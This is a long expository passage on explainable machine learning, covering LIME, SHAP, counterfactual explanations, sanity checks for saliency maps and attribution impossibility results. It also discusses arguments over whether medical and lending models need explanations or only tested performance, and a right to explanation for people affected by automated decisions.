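They also tested LIME on models whose true reasons they knew. These were logistic regressions and decision trees trained to judge book and DVD reviews, each using at most ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that the models really used. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but it doesn't show how well LIME works on a large neural network, where nobody knows which words the model really used.

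LIME's best results came from finding faults in models. One black-box model sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy in testing. LIME's explanations showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. On new web pages about religion, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of these words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). As with the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, the fault raised the model's score in ordinary testing, but here the researchers found it without being able to read the model.

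In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The fault was also easy to display, because snow fills a patch of the picture. They note that highlighting patches could not explain a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro".

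### Dividing a score among the inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the widely used method SHAP. SHAP uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between one applicant's score and the average score.

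Suppose the bank's black box uses only income and debts, and the bank lends at scores of 0.45 or more. The average score is 0.50. If we know only the applicant's income, the expected score is 0.60. If we know only her debts, it is 0.30. If we know both, it is her actual score of 0.35, which is 0.15 below the average. How much each fact contributes depends on which one we learn first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders.

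| Order | Income's contribution | Debts' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25 |
| Debts first | 0.35 − 0.30 = +0.05 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Average | +0.075 | −0.225 |

The two averages sum to −0.15, as they should. For any number of inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the attribution to input i, n is the number of inputs, v(S) is the expected score when we know only the inputs in the set S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each order has a weight of one half.

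Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The attributions must add up to the model's output, and a missing input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, that input's attribution must not fall. LIME can violate these conditions with its usual weights, but Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make its fitting procedure produce Shapley values.

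Computing exact Shapley values takes four expected scores for two inputs but more than a billion for thirty, so software estimates the values from samples. It often also assumes that the inputs are independent. When it estimates the expected score for someone with our applicant's income, it then draws debts from all applicants, not just those who earn what she does. If income and debts are closely related, it may run the model on combinations that rarely occur.

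She can learn from the attribution that her debts more than account for her low score and that her income helped a little, but not how much debt to pay off, or even whether paying it off would raise her score. The two final numbers also don't show that income adds 0.10 when her debts aren't yet known but only 0.05 when they are.

### Finding a change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation is more directly useful to someone who wants a different result next time. Wachter and colleagues find one by keeping the model fixed and searching for an altered file x′ that minimises

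λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real file, y′ is the target score, and d measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The search repeats with larger values of λ until the altered file's score is close enough to y′.

The distance d has to compare changes in different units, such as pounds and percentage points, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people and add up the results. Suppose incomes typically vary by 6,000 and debts by 8 percentage points, and our applicant would reach 0.45 either with debts at 37% of her income or with an income of 40,000. Lowering her debts from 45% to 37% is a distance of 8/8 = 1. Raising her income from 28,000 to 40,000 is a distance of 12,000/6,000 = 2. The search therefore returns the change in debts, and the bank can write, "If your debts had been 37% of your income, we would have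 approved the loan."

That sentence is true of the model, because the bank ran the model on exactly that file. It doesn't mention that a higher income would also have changed the decision, or that her present income already counted in her favour. Wachter and colleagues partly accept Rudin's objection that the lender can't know which change would be easiest for the applicant. They note that a single counterfactual might depend on something the applicant can't change, and recommend offering several different ones.

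They demonstrated the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a simple measure of distance, the search produced impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The results made more sense after the researchers adjusted the distance and allowed only valid values for race. These results also revealed a bias, because the two black students in the example would have needed to score higher on the exam and to be white to get an average predicted grade.

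As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual explanation that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision. A bank could truthfully tell every refused applicant that smaller debts would have got them the loan, even if its model also penalised applicants for their ethnicity.

Counterfactuals work poorly for images. A change too small to see can make a network give a photograph an entirely different label, and telling a user about that change would explain little. Wachter and colleagues concluded that researchers would need better ways to describe realistic images before people could rely on counterfactuals for them. This somewhat weakens the case for counterfactuals, because they work best on tabular data, where a readable model is often about as accurate as a black box.

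### Testing saliency maps on scrambled networks

For images, the usual post-hoc explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Many maps look convincing because they outline the object in the picture.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. Their first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map ought to change considerably. Their second test trains a network on the same images with randomly shuffled labels, which it can memorise but which have no real connection to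 the images. If a map of a medical scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, the map can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a method that works from the last layer of image features. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces influence back through the network, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. The failing methods' maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that draws outlines without using the network.

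Two other methods gave mixed results. Maps from Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, still showed the outline of a bird when the weights were random. But the signs were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the label could now count against it. Someone looking only at the map's brightness might not have noticed anything wrong.

Some saliency methods passed these tests, so the results don't condemn saliency maps in general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. In its experiments, each image contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. The maps picked out that object and differed visibly from those of a random network, and both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. In a photograph of a single bird, any method that outlines the bird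 will seem to have found the right thing, so the original results may partly reflect the choice of pictures.

Researchers still use the tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the first one to HiT, a network designed so that users can see which patches of an image mattered. HiT's maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised its weights, from which the researchers concluded that the maps show what the model really uses. The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on what the network learned. A map could change with the weights and still highlight the wrong patches. The underlying difficulty, as the 2021 paper notes, is that nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

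### When methods disagree

A developer who can't check an explanation directly might compare it with another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

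Krishna and colleagues used the data scientists' complaints to define measures of how far two explanations agree. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that the two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that are in the same position in both lists. If LIME's top three inputs are debts, time in the job and postcode, and SHAP's are debts, income and time in the job, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 1/3.

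They compared six explanation methods on several models and four datasets. On a neural network trained on criminal records with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On images, the results depended on whether the inputs were large patches or single pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 for single pixels.

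Two explanations can differ and both be right, however, because methods measure different things. On the bank's first scorecard, a gradient ranks time in the job first, because another year adds four points, while another thousand of income or percentage point of debt changes the total by only one. The earlier comparison with an applicant who had three years in her job ranked debts first, yet both rankings describe the same simple rule exactly.

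Users often don't know which question a method answers. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen people who worked with machine learning and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them, with a setting that controls how much weight training gives to agreement. But methods can agree without being faithful to the model, since two methods could both miss the same postcode effect.

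### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions can answer what-if questions, such as whether paying off debt would raise an applicant's score. Its theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the model's output and the average output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

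A model with debts as its only input shows why this is a problem. If the applicant scores 0.35 and the average score is 0.50, a complete method must give debts an attribution of −0.15. Suppose two such models both give her 0.35, but if she paid her debts down to 40%, model A would raise her score to 0.40 and model B would lower it to 0.30. Both models can still have an average score of 0.50, because they can also differ for people whose debts are far from hers. Debts would then get an attribution of −0.15 under both models, although paying off some debt would help her only under model A.

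The proof extends this trick to many inputs. Whatever a model does near one case, someone can build another that behaves differently there but gets the same attribution, by adjusting its outputs elsewhere. To state the result exactly, suppose a user looks only at the attribution and has to decide between behaviour A and behaviour B. The user's specificity is the chance of accepting A when A is true, and the sensitivity is the chance of detecting B when B is true, each measured on the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

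specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the inputs vary continuously or take more than a few values, and that the data used for the average include cases outside the range in question. It also assumes that the family of models is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere. Neural networks usually meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods correctly identify what a linear model does.

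The result is also about the worst case, so it doesn't show whether SHAP misleads people about typical trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They changed one input at a time and checked whether its attribution had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at choosing which direction to move an input and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

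Defenders of SHAP can reply that it correctly compares a score with the average, as it was built to do, and that the mistake is to read the result as advice. That is a fair defence of the formula, but people do make this mistake in serious settings. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the survival results, an inference that is not generally valid.

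Bilodeau and colleagues still offer a way to explain black boxes. They recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether lower debts would help our applicant, the bank can try 44%, 43%, 42% and so on. For very small changes, a plain gradient gives the right answer. The theorem also doesn't undermine Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals, since each one describes what the model did with a particular file.

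The number of runs required limits this approach. Trying 20 values of one input takes 20 runs, but trying every combination of 20 values for ten inputs takes about ten trillion. Direct testing is therefore much better at answering a specific question than at finding an effect nobody thought to ask about.

### Explanations that change when the model is retrained

Even an explanation that is right about one model may be wrong after the model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study inputs that carry much the same information, as income and the debt-to-income ratio often do in lending data. Two equally accurate models may rely on different inputs. If income matters more in the first model and the debt-to-income ratio matters more in the second, no single ranking of the inputs by importance can be faithful to both.

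One study describes a lender that trains the same kind of model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. SHAP could rank income first in about half the models and debts first in the rest, so the main reason given in a refusal letter might depend on chance. The study reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. These rankings measure overall importance and may be more or less stable than the reasons for a single refusal.

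Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the attributions, which they report reduces reversals to below 1%. Interchangeable inputs are then ranked as tied. But the average does not describe the one model that refused the applicant. The bank could solve that by basing its decisions on the average score of all 25 models, because an averaged model's Shapley values are the averages of the separate models' Shapley values.

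The central argument is short and easy to check. The survey figures need more caution, because the paper is a preprint whose results other researchers may not yet have reproduced, and it misstates Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that no method can be both complete and linear. The problem affects readable models as well as black boxes. Caraker and colleagues find that it is most extreme in Lasso, a method for fitting short linear formulas, because Lasso tends to keep one of two similar inputs and drop the other.

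### Who chooses the explanation

A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan has its own interests, and it can choose among several explanation methods, each with adjustable settings. In a 2023 blog post, Jessica Hullman, who works on statistical communication, described a talk on this problem by the theorist Ulrike Luxburg. Luxburg distinguished cooperative settings, where everyone wants an accurate explanation, from adversarial ones. A lender has little reason to reveal exactly what determined a decision, since applicants could then make the smallest change that gets them approved. Because the methods give different explanations, the lender can pick one that is faithful by some definition but hides what matters. Luxburg concluded that laws guaranteeing a right to an explanation overlook this problem.

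The bank could mislead without lying. It could report the counterfactual about debts and leave out one involving the applicant's postcode. With SHAP, it could choose a comparison group that makes debts look like the main reason, much as the choice of reference applicant determined the "principal reason" on the scorecard.

A regulator could remove much of this freedom by fixing the method, the comparison group and the measure of distance before the bank sees any results. It could also require several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, or let an auditor run the model on files the auditor chooses. The last option is probably the strongest, because the auditor could change only the postcode in thousands of files and count how many decisions changed. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual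 decisions would.

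## The case for relying on tested performance instead

An auditor can test a bank's model without explaining it, by changing only the postcode in thousands of loan files and counting how many decisions change. Some philosophers and doctors think confidence in an AI system should rest mainly on tests of how often it is right, and much less on whether anyone can say how it works. They have made this case mostly about medicine, where researchers have long tested treatments before doctors rely on them.

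Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. The names that kept recurring were Luciano Floridi, who made explicability an ethical principle, and the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more.

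### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

London's premise is that doctors know too little about causes to explain much of what they do. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to steady mood for half a century without being sure why it helps. Blackman and Veerapen quote other writers who add paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery to these examples.

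He also holds that careful tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. Surgeons once preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer, because a theory of the disease implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because more people in that group were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

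London's remaining premise is that inaccuracy harms patients. Suppose a black box finds 90 of every 100 cancers on a set of scans and a readable model finds 85, with equally many false alarms. A hospital that picks the readable model misses five more cancers in every hundred, so it needs some reason to think that readability will help patients enough to offset that harm. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, they should prefer the system that performs best in tests, even if nobody can explain it.

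This conclusion matters only where the interpretable model is less accurate. On tabular data, explainable boosting machines often match the best black-box models, so a hospital may lose no accuracy by choosing an interpretable model. London's argument is much stronger for scans and free text.

The comparison with medicines has weaknesses too. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. A test of last year's version may therefore not cover this year's. They add that how aspirin works is a fact of nature, while how an algorithm works depends on us. Developers can sometimes make an algorithm easier to understand by choosing a simpler model.

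A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen objects that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient she weighed. She might hold back if people of the patient's age or ethnicity were rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can make the same comparison for a black box by checking who was in its training data. That seems right if the developer publishes this information, though she can compare only the characteristics she thinks of.

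### Explanations for one patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) call current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope" in their paper's title. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument before replying to it. Ghassemi and her colleagues think post-hoc explanations can help people study a model over many cases, but not decide about one patient. They argue that a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation of a single output is sensible, and so relies on unsupported intuition.

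A heat map shows only which pixels influenced a model's output. If the map highlights the kidney on a scan, a doctor may assume that the model recognised a kidney, but the model may have responded to something else in the same place.

Ghassemi would still use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, as she recommended in a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. LIME's best results came from audits of this kind, such as the one that exposed the classifier that relied on message headers.

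Cinà and colleagues answer that the objection applies mostly to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, while each entry in a health record has a clear meaning. If an explanation singles out a patient's weight and blood glucose, a doctor can consider whether those are good reasons for the prediction. This tells her whether the reasons are plausible, but not whether the model used them. SHAP did little better than guessing in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, on tables as well as images. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* also finds that post-hoc explanations for images are unstable and often reflect the model's logic poorly.

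Ghassemi and her colleagues' argument does not apply to models that people can read. With a scorecard, a doctor can check the reasons for an individual patient's result by adding up the points.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions interpretability as a goal. In Andrea Pederferri's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and similar terms are unclear and hard to put into technical practice, and that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness or privacy. She concludes that developers should pursue those ends directly, with whatever tools work. A bank worried about discrimination could run the postcode audit without explaining any single refusal.

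The field's conflicting definitions support her claim about clarity, at least for the general term. The claim is less convincing for a particular model, since anyone can list every total a three-line scorecard can produce. Her conclusion works best for dangers people have already thought of. The bank can test for discrimination by postcode because somebody thought of postcodes, but someone who reads a model may notice a problem nobody had thought to test for.

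### Justified belief without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use a form of reliabilism to explain why good results can be enough for belief. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, a person with good eyesight is justified in believing there is a cup on the table, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work.

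Their example is a black box that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff are justified in trusting a dose, on this theory, because a reliable system produced it. The theory, which Durán first developed with Formanek, compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy | the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | an unreliable system has been lucky so far)

A bad system can get ten doses right in a row by luck, so staff need evidence that the success will continue. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds. Developers can compare the system's outputs with known answers and experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects something real or is an accident of how they built the model. They can also review past successes and failures, and consult experts. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, accepts occasional errors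 as long as the process is reliable overall.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't provide this kind of justification. If a hospital uses a second program to show how its black box works, the doctor has to trust that the second program describes the first correctly, and she can't see inside the second one either. Using a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem.

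This is a fair warning about heat maps, but a short scorecard doesn't need a second program to explain it. The regress also stops if someone changes a patient's file, runs the black box again and finds that the explanation correctly predicted the result. A reliabilist could reasonably reply that this is just another test.

It isn't entirely clear how much transparency the theory requires. Véliz and colleagues noticed that the same article both rejects transparency as a requirement and calls it necessary. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) present their theory as a genuine alternative that doesn't require examining the algorithm's inner workings. They add that their list of evidence can be extended and supports degrees of trust. But they don't rank the items, so a hospital can't use the theory to decide what to do about a system that tests well but has a poor record elsewhere.

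Even a justified belief in an algorithm's result does not settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of blood infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once because the infection can kill. Others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the result and are putting safety first.

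### What 300 correct answers show

A small test shows what the reliabilist gets. Suppose a hospital runs a model on scans from 300 patients whose diagnoses it already knows, and the model gets every one right. If the model's true error rate were 1%, it would have a 99% chance of being right about each patient, and its chance of being right about all 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A model with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore pass this test less than one time in twenty. If a model passes, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. For n cases without a mistake, the upper limit on the error rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n when n is large.

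| Cases tested, all correct | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This calculation doesn't depend on how the model works. It would be the same for a scorecard, a neural network or a radiologist, so the hospital can compare all three on the same scans, which is a simpler comparison than any explanation method offers.

The calculation requires the cases to be independent. If the 300 scans came from 30 patients, with ten nearly identical images of each, they would provide little more evidence than 30 independent scans, and the limit would rise to about 9.5%.

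Relying on tested performance also requires future patients to resemble the tested ones, which is harder to ensure. If 15 of the 300 patients had a rare condition that changes how their scans look, the test would show only that the error rate for that group is below 18%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a hospital would need 300 patients with the condition, and would have to test about 6,000 people if it didn't select patients who had it.

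Suppose the model misreads 10% of scans from people with the condition and 0.5% of all others. At a hospital where 5% of patients have the condition, its overall error rate is just under 1%. At a specialist clinic where 40% have it, the same model's error rate is 4.3%. The hospital's test was sound, but it measured the error rate only for that hospital's patients.

A model can also do well on test data by using a shortcut. The classifier that relied on message headers did well in testing because the test messages had the same headers, but it did far worse on new web pages.

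An average error rate also doesn't show which cases the model gets wrong, so a doctor who knows that it misreads 1% of scans doesn't know whether it has misread the one in front of her. A partial remedy is to have the model give an uncertainty estimate for each case, which Durán and Jongsma accept as further evidence. Proposals to show users predicted probabilities instead of reasons rest on the same idea. These figures need testing too, since a model can assign high confidence to wrong answers about patients unlike those in its training data.

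### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Epic, a US company that makes hospital records software, developed a model to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Based on studies at three sites, Epic reported an AUC with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies of the model, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70). This means the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it about two times in three, compared with the roughly four times in five implied by Epic's figures.

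The combined figure hides differences between hospitals that are far larger than chance would produce. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than tossing a coin, to 0.83. So with the same product, some hospitals got about the performance Epic had reported and others got nothing useful.

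Some models' performance drops less in outside studies. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 at one site for its model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital, and outside studies found an average of 0.70.

A model can fail for mundane reasons. Blackman and Veerapen quote a publication that describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease, which outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting meant that it could not grade many of the images. The same publication argues that results from drug trials carry over to new settings better than results from trials of AI models, because a model can perform much worse even at another hospital in the same city.

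Blackman and Veerapen regard this as a problem with the model and its training data. They think openness about how developers built and tested the model would reveal it, but explanations of individual outputs would not, because a wrong answer can come with a rational-looking explanation. The sepsis case gives their view some support, since testing in other hospitals exposed the weakness.

### Testing that continues after approval

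Defenders of tested performance can answer the sepsis case by calling for wider testing. External validation tests a model on patients from places that played no part in its development. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* did this for the second version of Epic's model, using 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, much better than the first version's. But results varied a good deal between institutions, and the model produced a great many alerts, most of them false. The researchers advise each hospital to check the model on its own patients, which hospitals often fail to do before they install such tools.

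A model can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alerts when an illness is rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them along with 10% of everyone else. It will flag 16 patients with sepsis and 98 without, so about one alert in seven will be right.

External validation tests a model at only one point in time. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that has learned, correctly, that cancers are more often severe in a district with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, so the model may overdiagnose people who live there. Hospitals could catch many mistakes by monitoring models in use, as defenders of testing would recommend, but monitoring is poor at detecting overdiagnosis. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have caused harm, the patient recovers and the case looks like a success. Véliz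 and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment.

Trials can also address a separate objection, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, that accurate predictions do not guarantee healthier patients. People respond differently to an algorithm's advice than to their own judgement or a colleague's, so even a very accurate system may change decisions for the worse. A trial can assign some doctors to work with the system and others without it, then compare their patients' outcomes. This measures the doctor and the AI together, as a hospital would use them.

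Cinà and colleagues agree that no explanation can replace such evidence, but they think its defenders offer a false choice between testing a model and understanding it. Trials are slow and expensive, their participants often differ from ordinary patients, and most new medicines tested in them fail. They argue that it would be unwise to start many trials of models whose workings are entirely unknown. An explanation might let developers discard an implausible model before any patient depends on it. For instance, a trial might eventually have exposed the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, but only after the model had put asthmatics at risk.

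In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it prevents models from working on new patients or prevents doctors and models from deciding well together. A hospital can measure how well a model does on new patients, and how well doctors decide with it, without looking inside the model. If the results are bad, though, someone has to find out why before fixing the problem, and measurements alone may not be enough.

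Regulation already combines the two approaches to some extent. Cinà and colleagues say that thorough evaluation is often the default under current rules, and that various governing bodies treat explainability as one of several requirements to be balanced. The European Union's AI Act includes transparency requirements, and European rules on medical devices also cover user training. Cinà and colleagues do not think any explanation method is mature enough to be made compulsory, and suggest instead that regulators let developers choose a method and require them to justify the choice. They would also let the need for explanation vary with the task. Software that only speeds up the reconstruction of scans might need none, while a tool that predicts complications might need one if doctors have to judge the reasons behind its prediction.

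## The case that an explanation is owed to the person affected

Even an accurate lending model will refuse some people who would have repaid, and some whose files contain a mistake. Its low error rate doesn't help them get the decision changed. Some philosophers therefore argue that the bank owes every refused applicant an explanation, however well its model does in tests.

### What people need reasons for

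The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh develops this argument in detail in *The Right to Explanation*. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. It was complex and its developer kept it secret, so teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

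Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to look after their own interests when an institution has power over them. Someone refused a loan needs to know what the bank took into account so that she can correct an error or challenge an unfair decision. She also needs to know the lending rules so that she can plan, perhaps by paying off debt before she applies again. And for the public to have a say in whether banks should use postcodes, people need to know that banks use them and why.

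Being useful to applicants isn't enough to make something their right. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh sets three conditions for a right to explanation. The interest it protects must be important, widespread and under threat. Explanations must protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and the burden of providing them must be one that nobody could reasonably reject. She thinks the interest is important enough when people can't realistically avoid an institution that has power over them. Courts and welfare offices clearly qualify. A bank plausibly does where people need credit to lead an ordinary life, though she leaves open exactly how far the right extends in private business.

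Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that it isn't enough to give people evidence of unfairness and leave the rest to auditors. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. Someone who learns that she was turned down for a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor sign of it.

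Vredenburgh wants institutions to state the rule they applied and their main reasons for having it, which she calls a normative explanation. To help people plan, she also wants a causal explanation of what people generally have to do to get the result the rule rewards. This differs from Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the model's output. Suppose a bank's model gives lower scores to people who apply late at night, because such people repaid less often in the past. The bank could truthfully tell an applicant that applying in the morning would have raised her score. Vredenburgh would also want the bank to tell the applicant what actually helps borrowers repay, which gives people less reason to game the system.

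The condition about cost is the hardest to meet. A short explanation may leave out what matters, a full one may be useless to anyone who can't afford an expert, and tailoring explanations to each applicant could cost the bank too much. Vredenburgh proposes explaining the general rules and giving people free expert help.

She gives the example of an algorithm the Australian government used to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 in the first six months and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned 1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 fortnights when they had no income and claimed benefits. Anyone who knows the rule can see the mistake without studying that person's case.

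But that rule was simple. For neural networks, Vredenburgh relies partly on methods that build a simpler copy of the model, and she says these explanations can be produced cheaply. Rudin's objection applies to these methods, because some applicants get a false reason when the copy disagrees with the model. Vredenburgh herself says that false explanations are useless or harmful.

Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want on moral grounds are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. That would probably reveal a model that treats a whole group unfairly, but it wouldn't help an applicant whose debts the bank had counted twice.

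### Trust or autonomy

Philosophers who accept the principle of explicability disagree about its purpose, and the purpose they choose affects who should receive an explanation and how full it should be. On the trust-based view, as Cheon describes it, explanations allow the people affected by a decision to have warranted trust in the system. Simply making them trust it more might be good for business, but it isn't a moral duty.

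Cheon adopts an account of trustworthiness that requires both competence and responsiveness, which means caring that someone is counting on you. A model can be competent, but only people and institutions can be responsive, so the applicant is really trusting the bank, its developers and its regulators. On this view, she is the obvious person to receive the explanation. It should give her enough information to judge whether the process was fair, but it needn't explain how every part of the model works.

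On the autonomy-based view, explanations give people control over algorithms. Robbins, its main defender in Cheon's account, argues that people who use an algorithm to make decisions should be able to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule its output. By that reasoning, the loan officer has the first claim to an explanation. The officer's explanation probably has to be fuller than the applicant's, because the officer must know where the model goes wrong and when to disregard its output.

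Robbins thinks explanations do little for the applicant, because she lacks the expertise to judge whether a high ratio of debt to income is a fair reason to refuse her a loan. Cheon replies that the applicant may need an explanation even if it isn't sufficient by itself, and that the officer's control is not its only purpose. Vredenburgh's normative explanation suggests a more practical answer, that the bank should tell her why the ratio matters. She can also notice that the bank has her debts wrong without knowing anything about lending.

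Cheon concludes that both the officer and the applicant should receive explanations, for different purposes. But trust seems the weaker basis for the applicant's claim. If warranted trust were the only aim, a good independent audit might provide it, and the bank could just send her the auditor's certificate. Cheon accepts that nobody needs to know how a pill works if tests have proved it safe and effective and people know when to use it. But even after a perfect audit, the applicant would still need reasons in order to contest the refusal or plan her next application. Being able to do these things is also a form of autonomy, though it is hers and not the officer's.

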